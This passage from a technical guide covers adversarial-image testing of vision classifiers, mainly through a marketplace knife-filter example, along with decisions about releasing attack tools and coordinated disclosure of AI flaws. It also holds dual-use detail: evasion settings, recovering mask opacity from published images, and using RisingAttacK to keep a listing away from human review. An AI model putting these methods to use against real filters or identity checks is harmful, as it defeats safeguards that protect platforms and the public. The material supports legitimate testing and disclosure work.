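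Releasing the classifier as it is would make sense only if masked uploads were rare. Suppose sellers upload 10,000 banned listings a month and a share s of those sellers try all four masks. The original classifier would miss 1,000 listings regardless of masks and another 2,970·s because of them. The hardened one would miss 1,200 + 1,760·s. If 10% of sellers use masks, the original misses 1,297 listings and the hardened version 1,376. If all of them do, the figures are 3,970 and 2,960. The hardened version is better once s exceeds about 17%.

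Carlini and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Where attacks are unlikely and their consequences mild, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much to accept. But the marketplace shouldn't treat last month's share of attackers as fixed, because sellers whose unaltered photographs are rejected after release have a reason to learn about masks.

Limits reduce what an attacker can do or gain. The marketplace could close accounts after repeated rejections, hide the classifier's confidence scores, or use the classifier only for goods that do little harm if they slip through. Closing accounts would protect only weakly here, since mask C alone breaks 15% of the images on the original classifier and a seller needs only one attempt to use it.

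Human review works when the classifier can flag its uncertain predictions. For a model that can refuse to answer, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting a curve that shows how the refusal threshold affects results on ordinary inputs. The next table shows the threshold's effect in the marketplace example, still with invented numbers. The marketplace has a million listings a month, 10,000 of them for banned goods. Every seller of banned goods tries all four masks, a reviewer needs 30 seconds per listing, and reviewers catch 95% of the banned items they see. The last column covers only the 8,800 banned items that the hardened classifier would have caught if their images were unaltered.

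| Ordinary listings sent to review | Successfully masked items sent to review | Review time per month | Masked items that still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 1,760 (20.0%) |
| 2% | 70% | 175 hours | 590 (6.7%) |
| 4% | 85% | 342 hours | 339 (3.9%) |

Sending 4% of ordinary listings to review brings the estimate for the whole system below the 5% pass mark, but it requires about two full-time reviewers and makes some 40,000 honest sellers wait a short time. This is the best of the four options for the marketplace, because an illegal knife sale can do serious harm and a reviewer can prevent it before the listing appears. However, the option depends on masked pictures looking unusual to the classifier. If a mask makes the classifier confidently wrong, few of the affected listings will reach a reviewer, so the tester has to measure the referral rate on masked pictures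 rather than infer it from ordinary ones.

Delaying release can also do harm. If the marketplace already runs an older classifier that the same masks defeat 40% of the time, holding back the new one for six months to get a better result leaves the worse one in service. A carmaker, however, can usually keep selling the car without a new road-sign reader, so a patch that works along the whole approach to a sign is a good reason to wait, even if few people would ever make one.

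The marketplace should keep sampling real listings after release, whichever option it chooses. The 20% figure is a forecast based on four masks, and the first sign that sellers have found a fifth mask will probably be buyers reporting more banned items.

### What a test report must contain

Two published attack success rates may not measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a comparison is meaningful only if both rates estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately. A rate for one attempt and a rate for the best of three attempts do not estimate comparable quantities, however many images the testers used. In the example, a competitor who reported 15% for mask C alone would seem to have a safer classifier than one who reported 25% for all three masks, even if the classifiers were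 identical.

To let other people repeat the test and compare the results, a report should state:

- the exact model version, how the system resizes, compresses and filters its input, and whether the test covered the model alone or the whole system
- the threat model, including the errors the attacker wants, their access to the model and their number of attempts
- the source of the test images, how the tester selected them, the number in each class, and an index for every image
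- every mask's shape, colours, density, opacity and covered area, with the version of the generator and its random seed
- for optimised attacks, the code, loss function, step size, number of steps and starting points
- accuracy on unaltered images, the attack success rate for each mask, the worst-case attack success rate and robust accuracy, with the counts behind each percentage
- the intervals, the method used to calculate them, and what the tester treated as independent (images, sellers or scenes)
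- any images left out because people couldn't recognise them, and how people did on the rest
- the masks used in hardening, the masks held out, and how many times the tester had already used each held-out mask
- the pass mark, the date on which the developer set it, any later change, and the decision that followed

If people or another model graded the answers, the report should also give the graders' error rates for each system separately. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and an automatic judge correctly grades about 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

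Small slips in a report can make a result hard to trace. In the write-up of the hardening experiment, the best results on new colours come from a model called "ResNet50-v4", but the list of training settings stops at v3. The description of v4's training matches v3, so they are almost certainly the same model.

The most useful attachment is the table of individual results, with one row per image and one column per attack. Anyone can use it to recalculate the worst case for a different set of masks, check the intervals or compare two models on the images that both got right. Chouldechova and colleagues found that errors in published rates often can't be corrected afterwards unless the testers kept records this detailed. Carlini and colleagues also ask developers to release the tested model and the code, since a written description rarely covers every setting. They warn that a test can satisfy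 every item on their checklist and still miss a weakness, so an outsider's attempt to break the model is still more useful than a completed checklist.

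## Deciding whether to publish the tool

After the marketplace has made its decision, the tester still has a program that gets pictures of knives past a classifier. Other developers could use it to test their own filters, and people who sell knives could use it to evade such filters. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *ATLAS* (2020). Its July 2026 version warns that attackers can weaponise research libraries that testers also use, such as CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Whether a release does more good than harm depends largely on what it adds to the tools each side already has.

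### The case for release

Developers can run a test only if they have access to it. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), red-teaming tools for AI exist mostly as research code, which is often unmaintained. The paper recommends that AI red teams share their tools, as security testers did with Kali Linux and Metasploit, two collections of hacking tools that companies use to test their own networks.

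Publishing the code also lets other people find its mistakes. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences and reported that only half came with public code. They want researchers to treat errors as inevitable and to publish code so that others can correct them. For example, the AttackBench team could find crashes and weak default settings only because the code was available to run.

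Withholding a program that adds overlay masks keeps very little from attackers, because anyone with an image editor can lay circles over a photograph.

### The case for restraint

The comparison with Kali Linux is imperfect because flaws in a vision model are usually harder to fix than bugs in ordinary software. When a tool exposes a software bug, the vendor can often correct a few lines and send out an update, but a vision model has no faulty line to correct, so the developer has to retrain it or build defences around it. Copies already installed in phones and cars may also stay in use for years.

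Many developers won't harden their models at all. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite a study of 28 companies in which only 6 were ready to assign staff to the work. They also say that training a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual computation. Further training on overlay masks, as in the ResNet50 experiment, takes far less computation.

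For some companies, leaving the model alone is a reasonable choice. In the cost model of Raff and his co-authors, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z is the accuracy lost through hardening. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, that the hardened model does as well on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Ignoring the cost of training, hardening then breaks even when

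z = p · A

If a model is 95% accurate and attackers supply 1% of its inputs, hardening it is worthwhile only if its accuracy falls by no more than 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss rises to about 8.7 points.

Publishing a tool can raise p, the attackers' share. If ready-made masks increased it from 1% to 5%, the acceptable loss would rise from 0.95 to 4.75 points, and some developers who had sensibly done nothing would need to retrain. The team that publishes the tool creates this work for them, but may also protect them from an attacker who would have found the same weakness and told nobody.

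### What a release adds for each kind of generator

The list of settings that work is the sensitive part of a tool that tests overlay masks. The sweep described earlier had 240 combinations of shape, opacity, density and colour. Suppose 12 of them get a particular photograph past the filter, and the marketplace closes an account after two rejected uploads. A seller who tries two combinations at random has a 9.8% chance that at least one works, while a seller who has read which setting works best may need only one attempt.

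Secrecy gives less protection against a seller who can try all 240 combinations on a public model from the same family as the marketplace's, because the best combination will often work on the marketplace's model too. Many effective settings also already appear in the research papers.

Publishing code for a region optimiser gives attackers little new, because the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox already includes a patch attack. A finished patch helps them more, because it saves them the computation and anyone who can paste or print a picture can use it. But ready-made patches like those of Pintor and colleagues lose much of their effect on other models, so a general patch works poorly against a particular product. A patch optimised against one named product is more dangerous, because it works at once and requires no skill.

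Publishing a trained generator's weights saves an attacker the most work, because the training is already done. The training code is less sensitive, because an attacker would still need the computers, the images and some expertise. Single perturbations that work on many images, such as those in X-TransferBench, raise the same concern as published weights, though a new collection adds risk only to the extent that it works better than those already public.

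Finished test images are usually much less harmful than the tool. An altered photograph of a canoe doesn't help anyone sell a knife unless they can extract the adversarial pattern and apply it to their own picture.

### What real attackers have used

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from an attacker computing gradients. They then studied the commercial phishing detector mentioned earlier. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages (NIST's account of the study gives 4,600), and the vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that people have known for decades.

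A later paper, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), describes all 9,000 pages as evading the detector. This overstates the result, because the detector had flagged them as uncertain and human experts then examined them.

Expertise in phishing also beat computation in a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. However, the winners were the last to submit, and the third-placed team was the first. Counting queries therefore underestimates the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out the time people spend on it.

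Attackers also have to beat a whole system rather than a single model. Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several layers, and the first ones block large-scale attacks, such as those that need repeated queries. Few events reach the deep-learning model in the last layer, so a published tool that fools only that model wouldn't get spam through by itself.

MITRE's catalogue is consistent with these findings. It separates incidents from exercises and labels each technique "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". It labels changing an input by hand "Realized", but optimising an image, whether with full access to the model, with queries or through a surrogate, only "Demonstrated".

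The fraud against ID.me, which used wigs and forged licences, was a real incident, but the catalogue's printed-patch case was an exercise. A red team at MITRE opened an ordinary account with a commercial face-identification service and queried it to learn which people it could recognise. The team then trained a surrogate on public data, optimised a patch over many simulated views and printed it. The patch made the service return a wrong identity that the team had chosen. In another exercise, a red team at Microsoft built a program that kept altering a picture, too slightly for people to notice, until the model got it wrong. These exercises show that skilled people can fool working systems with altered images, but they are not evidence that criminals do so.

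The catalogue also labels attackers obtaining public attack code as "Realized". But that entry includes software not designed for adversarial attacks, so the label doesn't show that anyone has used a research library to fool a vision model.

Attackers have strong reasons to fool vision models. MITRE cites an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system that caused losses of over $77 million. Some criminals also pay for ready-made tools. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of records like MITRE's, includes a 2024 entry on ProKYC, a program that forges identity documents and videos of faces to get past identity checks. ProKYC doesn't use masks, but its sale to criminals suggests that people would use a convenient tool for fooling a profitable target.

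Later papers have continued the argument about whether real attackers use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best. An attacker could do the same with images, and an overlay sweep is a simple version of that search.

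Apruzzese and colleagues ask in their slides whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The evidence is good enough to show that many attackers succeed with simple methods. It is a weaker guide to what they would do after a release because, as the same team points out, attackers choose the easiest method that works. If computing a patch is rare because it takes skill and time, a tool that removes both obstacles could make it more common.

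### When the altered image is the defence

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to tell people from bots. Here the altered image defends the website against an attacker who uses a model to read it. Jabary and colleagues rebuilt hCaptcha's masks for this defensive use. They wanted masks that a large CAPTCHA service could apply easily and that would work against many models, since a website can't know which model a bot will use.

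The effect of a release therefore depends on who is using the vision model.

| What the team publishes | Effect on a marketplace filter | Effect on a CAPTCHA |
|---|---|---|
| A mask generator | Helps testers, and also sellers of banned goods | Helps the website make puzzles, and also helps bot makers produce training pictures |
| A model hardened against the masks | Helps the marketplace catch masked pictures | Could help a bot read the puzzles |

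Jabary's team suggested studying how well models learn from masked images, and ETH-DISCO has now released a hardened version of CLIP, trained further on ImageNet pictures under hCaptcha-style masks. Because CLIP matches pictures with words, a bot could use such a model to look for a bus among nine masked photographs without specific training on buses.

Bots may be able to solve many puzzles without the tool. The best classifier that Jabary's team tried on hCaptcha images was right 94.39% of the time. If a puzzle required nine independent correct answers, that classifier would solve about 59% of puzzles, while a hardened model that was right 98% of the time would solve about 83%. A small gain per image could therefore still matter to someone running thousands of bots.

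The 98% figure is invented. ETH-DISCO's model card, the short description that accompanies the download, lists no test results, limits or intended uses. It doesn't mention any use by bots either, and the potential for misuse isn't evidence that the model has been misused. A website could respond by changing its masks, since the hardened ResNet50 models did worse on colours missing from their training.

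A good model card would state which masks the developers used, how accurate the model is on masks it hasn't seen, and whether they tested it on real CAPTCHA puzzles. CAPTCHA services could then judge whether to change their masks. Bot makers could also learn from the results on real puzzles, so the developers could send those results to the CAPTCHA services before publishing them.

### RisingAttacK and BlackIce

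RisingAttacK is an attack program by Thomas Paniagua, Chinmay Savadikar and Tianfu Wu of North Carolina State University. The university announced it in 2025 in *New Attack Can Make AI 'See' Whatever You Want*. An attacker can use it to choose as many as 30 of a model's top labels and their order. The program starts from the Jacobian, a table of how fast each label's score changes as each pixel changes. It then finds a few patterns across the whole picture that affect the relevant scores most, combines them into a small perturbation, and repeats the process until the labels come out in the chosen order.

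A safeguard suggested earlier sends a marketplace listing to a reviewer if "knife" is among the model's top five labels. An attacker who has the model's weights could use RisingAttacK to avoid this review by filling all five places with kitchen appliances.

Wu says the purpose of the work is that "you must identify a vulnerability in order to defend against it". This is a good reason to do the research and tell developers about it, but it doesn't by itself require making the code public. The university separately says that the team published the program so other researchers could test neural networks with it. The team released it before developing a defence, which they name as a future goal.

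Publishing RisingAttacK probably adds little risk. It is a white-box attack, and the team tested it on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ViT-B and DeiT-B, four standard classifiers that anyone can study. It also improves on QuadAttacK, an earlier attack with a similar purpose. NC State claims that RisingAttacK works on "all of the most widely used AI computer vision systems", which goes well beyond tests of four classifiers. A team that publishes an attack should describe its reach more carefully, because developers use such claims to decide what to fix first.

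BlackIce (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025), by contrast, makes existing attacks easier to run. It puts 14 open-source tools and the software they need into one container. Most of the tools test language models, but CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox can attack vision models. Both depend on older software that conflicts with the newer tools, so BlackIce installs each in its own isolated environment.

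Kaplan's team wants both novices and experts to be able to test AI systems, and there is a need for this. *AVISE* (2026) argues that the steep learning curve for adding new attacks and systems to the Toolbox limits what security staff can test with it. The BlackIce paper doesn't discuss misuse, though easier installation also helps attackers. For image attacks the extra help is modest, because someone who needed BlackIce to install the Toolbox would still have to choose a surrogate, write a suitable loss and check that the result transfers.

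Software agents may soon do much of that work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain language, assembles and runs the attacks, and writes the report. If agents like this become common, withholding an installation guide or a list of settings will protect less than it does now, because an agent could search for the settings itself. Whether the team has published something hard to reproduce would matter more.

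### Choosing what to release

A team can publish part of its work, or publish it later.

| Option | What defenders can do | What attackers don't get | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full code and settings | Repeat the test and correct its errors | Nothing | Overlays, and optimisers much like public ones |
| Code without tuned settings | Run the method, but not repeat the exact result | The settings that work best | An overlay that works unusually well on a live service |
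| Test images only | Compare models on the same files | The program, and sometimes the settings | Comparisons between models |
| Access on request | Use everything, once the team has approved them | The files, unless a recipient leaks them | Weights of a trained generator, or a patch that transfers well |
| Delay until a fix | At first, only the affected developers can test | Everything, until publication | A patch that defeats one named product |

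Leaving out the tuned settings conflicts with the previous section's advice that the test report list all of them. The developer and its auditors can have the full report while the public gets a shorter one. The shorter report is harder to check, because an outsider who measures a different failure rate can't tell whether the model or the settings caused the difference. One compromise is to publish a standard set of masks chosen before the test, along with their full results, and withhold only the strongest setting found afterwards.

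Publishing only images can still reveal the mask's opacity and color. Suppose two pixels under the same shape had values of 200 and 180 in the original photograph and have values of 100 and 90 in the altered one. The difference between them has shrunk from 20 to 10, so the original contributes half of each altered value and the mask's opacity is about 128. Half of 200 is 100, so the mask adds no brightness and must be black. Anyone with both pictures can do this calculation, and ImageNet's originals are easy to get. To keep the settings private, the team has to use original pictures that it doesn't publish. Images also can't serve as a held-out test once they are public.

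Releasing only the images can still be useful. The companion page of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* offers screenshots of the 100 phishing pages, and the 2024 follow-up used them to study how people perceive such pages. Attackers learned little from the release because real attackers had made the pages.

Access on request works only if somebody checks the requests. MITRE notes that attackers may open accounts to obtain files that require registration, so collecting only a name and an email address isn't much of a barrier. Checking employers or references is stronger, but it takes staff time and can shut out small companies and independent researchers. The team should decide in advance who qualifies and how quickly it will answer.

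Delaying publication makes sense only when someone can use the time, so the team has to tell the affected developers before the delay starts. The delay also needs an end date, because a weakness in a widely used encoder may never be completely fixed. Waiting achieves little for an ordinary grid of circles, since attackers can already draw one.

For most masked generators, it is best to publish the code and withhold the few finished files that would work immediately against a live product. Overlay programs and ordinary optimisers add little to the tools already public, and publishing them gives developers a test they can run and check. The case for withholding is strongest for trained weights and patches that transfer well to commercial systems, especially systems that could injure someone.

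### Questions to answer before release

1. What could an attacker do with this release that they couldn't do last week with an image editor, a public library and a public model?
2. Which files work immediately on an attacker's own picture, and how much skill and computation would it take to recreate them?
3. Does the attack work on a complete product that people use now, or only on a bare research model?
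4. Who would suffer from an error, and could a person step in before the harm occurs?
5. Can the affected developers fix the weakness, and how long would it take to update the copies already in use?
6. Is the vision model the defender's tool or the attacker's, and does the answer change for any likely user, such as a CAPTCHA service?
7. Which defenders will actually run the tool, and would test images or access on request be enough for them?
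8. Could someone recover the withheld settings from the published pictures, the paper or earlier versions of the code?
9. Does the documentation state what the tool does, which systems the team tested, where the attack failed and how to defend against it?
10. Who will answer questions, correct mistakes and decide what to do if someone reports misuse?

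## Reporting a weakness to those who can fix it

Coordinated disclosure is one way to organise a delay before publication. The person who finds a weakness privately tells those who can fix it, and the two sides agree on a date to publish. Security researchers developed the practice for ordinary software. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such reports since 1988, and its *CVD Guide* grew out of that work. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) sets out requirements and recommendations for vendors. ISO, the international standards body, confirmed the standard in 2024 and marked it for revision in September 2025.

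### The six steps

1. Confirm the flaw. Repeat the attack on new pictures and on the version now in use, with the controls described earlier, so that damage from resizing doesn't pass for a weakness in the model.
2. Find the owner. Many websites have a file called security.txt that names a contact for security reports. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two companies that handle such reports for vendors, list other contacts.
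3. Report privately. Use the vendor's own channel, explain who could be harmed and how, and ask for an acknowledgement.
4. Agree on a date to publish, with a rule for extending it.
5. Help verify the fix. Test the repaired version with the original attack and with one adapted to the repair.
6. Publish. The finder and the vendor release their accounts together, with the affected versions, the remedy and credit for the finder.

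Finders often set their own deadline for the fourth step. The *Responsible disclosure policy* of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, sets a deadline of 60 days and allows 30 more in special circumstances. The 60 days begin when HiddenLayer discovers the flaw or receives a written report of it, so any time its staff spend confirming the flaw leaves the vendor less time to repair it. A tester who expects the vendor to retrain a model should count the deadline from the day the vendor receives the report.

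Contacting the vendor is often the hardest step in reporting a weakness in an AI product. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build AI products and found no public reporting channel at 96 of them, or 36%. Only 8% of model providers lacked one, compared with 68% of companies selling data-science and machine-learning platforms. A tester who can't find a contact, or gets no answer, can ask CERT/CC to approach the vendor.

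### Reporting a failure rate

The weakness the tester has measured is a failure rate across many pictures. Vendors aren't used to receiving a rate, and it changes what counts as a repair. Each altered file still gets the same answer every time from one version of the classifier, much as an ordinary software bug usually appears whenever the same input reaches the same version of a program.

Suppose a tester sends a vendor ten pictures that a model gets wrong, and the vendor adds them to the training data. The updated model might get all ten right and still fail on a quarter of new pictures made the same way. The vendor would learn more by taking 60 new pictures that the updated model classifies correctly, altering them the same way, and testing the model again. If it still got all 60 right, its true failure rate on such pictures would probably be below 5%, by the 3/n rule used earlier to size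 a test set.

Both sides therefore need to agree on a target. A tester who demands zero failures before publishing will probably wait forever.

### CERT/CC's note on a flaw without a fix

In March 2020, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the method developers use to train almost all neural networks. Such notes normally list the products that have a flaw and give instructions for fixing it. This one describes a "vulnerability in the algorithm", lists no vendors and leaves the severity score blank. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note didn't concern any particular product.

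CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training on adversarial images, testing against known attacks and surrounding the model with other protections. It also warned that preprocessing the input or obscuring the gradients fails against an attacker who knows about the defence. The attacks known at the time took between seconds and weeks of computation on ordinary hardware.

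The note's formal definition is too strong if read literally. It describes a network as vulnerable because someone can find a picture x' within an arbitrarily small distance ε of the original x that gets an arbitrarily different label. But a network's scores change continuously as the picture changes. If the correct label leads by 4, and changing every colour value by up to ε can reduce that lead by at most 0.5·ε, then no change with ε below 8 can alter the answer. The practical warning doesn't depend on the stronger claim, since even the best hardened network described earlier got more than a quarter of the small CIFAR-10 pictures wrong under an attack adapted to it.

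To lead to a repair, a report should name the model version, the attack and its measured success rate. A general warning about all neural networks is useful, but a marketplace can't learn from it whether its own filter lets pictures of knives through. The report should also ask for something the vendor can do, such as further training on masked pictures or human review of uncertain cases.

### When an adversarial image gets a CVE number

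The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system numbers publicly known security flaws so that vendors and customers know they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the numbers, and under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* each authority describes which vulnerabilities it covers. A report about an altered image can therefore qualify for a number with one vendor but not with another.

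OpenAI (2025) is a numbering authority for its own products. Its policy covers outsiders' reports of technical security flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. A picture that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's files would clearly qualify, but a picture of a panda that the chatbot calls a dog probably wouldn't, because the files and software remain intact.

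NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for the position in its title. According to its minutes, the CVE Board discussed a working group's draft playbook, which also located most problems in the applications built on models. The draft focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, and on bugs in the code that loads model files.

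A sensible argument for this position is that a CVE number is most useful when customers can respond by replacing version 2.1 with version 2.2, but every version of a neural network is vulnerable to adversarial images. If every published attack on every classifier received a number, customers would get a long list of entries with no fixes to install. However, a company that has built its product on someone else's encoder may have no way other than a CVE entry to learn that a particular version is unusually weak.

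The case for assigning a CVE number is strongest where image recognition is the security control. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a flaw in Windows Hello, which lets people sign in to a computer with their face or fingerprint. The flaw let an attacker at the machine impersonate another user, because the recognition system didn't adequately detect or handle adversarial changes to its input. OffSeq rates it medium severity.

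The Windows Hello flaw belongs to *CWE-1039* in MITRE's list of software weaknesses. This category covers automated recognition that doesn't properly handle adversarial changes to its input, and MITRE permits its use for real vulnerabilities only after careful review. The number of entries in the category is a poor guide to how many such flaws exist. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, for example, includes a 2023 flaw in Snort, a program that inspects network traffic, which let attackers bypass security policies in several Cisco products. A useful count requires sorting the entries by content, which *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) did for 2021 to 2025, using a system of AI agents to separate adversarial flaws from supply-chain ones.

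### What bug bounty rules accept

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reports that fall within its rules. Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the 264 vendors ran one, but only 18% of vendors mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. Only five vendors' policies mentioned adversarial examples, and four of those accepted them while one excluded them. Most vendors hadn't said what they would do with such a report, so this 80% acceptance rate may not hold for vendors in general.

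| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting round a model's safety rules) | 3 | 8 |

How a tester frames the finding may decide which row applies. The same altered picture might count as an adversarial example if it defeats a filter, or as a jailbreak if it makes a chatbot give advice it would normally refuse to give. Reporters should describe the actual harm and avoid distorting the facts to fit a row that offers payment.

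The most common reason for exclusion, given by eight vendors, was that the reporter had shown too little impact. Seven described the behaviour as expected, five cited problems that can't be reproduced, four accepted the risk as low and two said they couldn't patch the flaw. Several vendors made exceptions for flaws with demonstrable harm or strong evidence. A report therefore has a better chance if it shows that a seller can list a banned knife in three attempts, and includes files that reproduce this, than if it shows only that a grid of circles fools the classifier.

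The largest companies' reporting rules differ in ways that matter for images. According to Piao and colleagues, Google refuses reports of jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session and directs abuse reports to a separate programme. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that Google defined four kinds of prompt attack and accepted three under its vulnerability programme. OpenAI had one form for vulnerabilities and another for harmful content. Anthropic invited reports on any model-safety concern, and Microsoft published a separate severity scale for AI flaws.

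These rules leave unclear what happens to a picture that merely gets a wrong label. Google is concerned with harm beyond the user's own session, so it would probably be more receptive if the wrong label let one person defraud another. The rules also change often. Piao's team counted 205 AI-related changes across 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025, so a tester should save a dated copy of the policy in force when the work began.

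### How vendors have responded

Companies that receive a report of a weakness may do little about it. In 2021, Boucher and colleagues described changes to text that people can't see, such as adding an invisible character, that damaged the output of several companies' commercial language systems. According to Piao and colleagues, the team received little response to its disclosure, and most providers didn't fix the weakness at the time. As with adversarial images, a person saw the same content while the model gave a different answer, and many vendors shared the weakness.

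Microsoft treated the Windows Hello flaw differently in 2025. The flaw received a CVE number and a severity rating, and customers could find out which Windows versions it affected. This was probably because the flaw broke the product's promise that only the owner's face will unlock the computer. Microsoft alone also controlled the product and could send out an update. One case from each kind of product can't prove this explanation, but a tester can still use the comparison by naming in a report the promise that the failure breaks.

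Good contacts at a developer don't guarantee that it will act on a reported weakness. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he describes uneven responses. Developers listen, but they dispute severity, set the timetable for updates themselves and don't promise to act on a finding. His account concerns jailbreaks, and he has an interest in better treatment for outside testers, but an outsider reporting an altered photograph is unlikely to have an easier time.

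### Legal protection and the EU's reporting duties

A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the 120 that didn't. That makes about 54 policies, so only around one in five of the 264 vendors offered a safe harbour.

Even when a vendor offers a safe harbour, it may not cover adversarial images. Gleave notes that testing for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and that a safe harbour may not clearly apply to jailbreaks because security programmes often exclude them. The same doubt arises wherever a programme excludes altered images. A safe harbour also binds only the vendor that offers it, so it does not protect researchers from another company whose servers handle the images.

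In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy isn't a law and doesn't stop a company from suing. It also refers to security flaws, and it is debatable whether a model misreading a photograph counts as one.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places its reporting duties on manufacturers, not outside researchers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so a face-recognition lock that accepts an altered photograph could plausibly have one.

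The duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in somebody's system without permission, so a laboratory result alone wouldn't trigger it. If a lock seller found that burglars were using the photographs, the 24 hours would begin. The Act doesn't cover cars subject to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, and it generally doesn't cover websites that aren't part of a product. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to report vulnerabilities they find in a component to whoever maintains it, which could help the owner of a weak encoder learn of the flaw.

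### One report for several vendors

The European edition of the ISO disclosure standard (2020) describes coordination as especially important when several products share a weakness. Existing reporting forms make coordination laborious. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the number of fields ranged from 7 to 53. Only three systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Developers told them that a useful report gives the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

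Longpre's team found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute says that someone who finds a problem in one system usually isn't checking every other vendor's systems for it.

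The word "vulnerability" is part of the difficulty. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that flaws in machine-learning models differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need their own process. The broader term "flaw", which Longpre's team also uses, covers behaviour that breaks an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone intends harm. A road-sign reader that fails under a striped shadow has a flaw by this definition, even if no attacker is involved.

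Reporters using FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre's team built, first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The third question matters to anyone testing image models because just possessing or sending such images can be a crime. The system directs people reporting this material to the proper authorities. Other reporters fill in between six and 30 fields. The system then produces a single machine-readable report, and the reporter chooses who receives it.

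A report can go to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University, its specialists review the report and arrange disclosure among the affected vendors if they judge it necessary. They can also look for the same weakness in other products, issue CVE numbers and publish notes, which is much more than they did for the general warning of 2020.

FLARE-AI can't yet replace separate emails to each vendor. Only a few organisations were receiving reports from it when *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced its release on 1 July. Longpre's team consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions, but the team hasn't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. For now, a tester can use FLARE-AI to write one report, download it and send it to each vendor.

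Extra reports also take up the recipients' time. Participants at a forum in July 2026 discussed how AI tools are increasing the volume of reported vulnerabilities, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). A tester who sends 1,000 altered pictures as 1,000 separate flaws will add to the queue and probably delay the repair.

### A report on an encoder used by four products

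In an invented case, a tester examining a marketplace's filter computes one faint perturbation that works on many photographs. The filter uses version 2.1 of a public image encoder, as do a photo-search program, a chatbot and an identity-check company's product. The tester has permission to test the marketplace's complete system, and can run open copies of the photo-search program and the chatbot on a private computer. The identity-check company offers neither permission nor an open copy.

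For each tested product, the tester alters 400 pictures that the product handled correctly beforehand. The intervals below use Wilson's formula.

| Product | Pictures broken | 95% interval | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace filter | 148 of 400 (37.0%) | 32.4% to 41.8% | Let a banned item go on sale |
| Photo search | 220 of 400 (55.0%) | 50.1% to 59.8% | Return the wrong holiday pictures |
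| Shopping chatbot, with a fully retrained encoder | 18 of 400 (4.5%) | 2.9% to 7.0% | Misdescribe a product |
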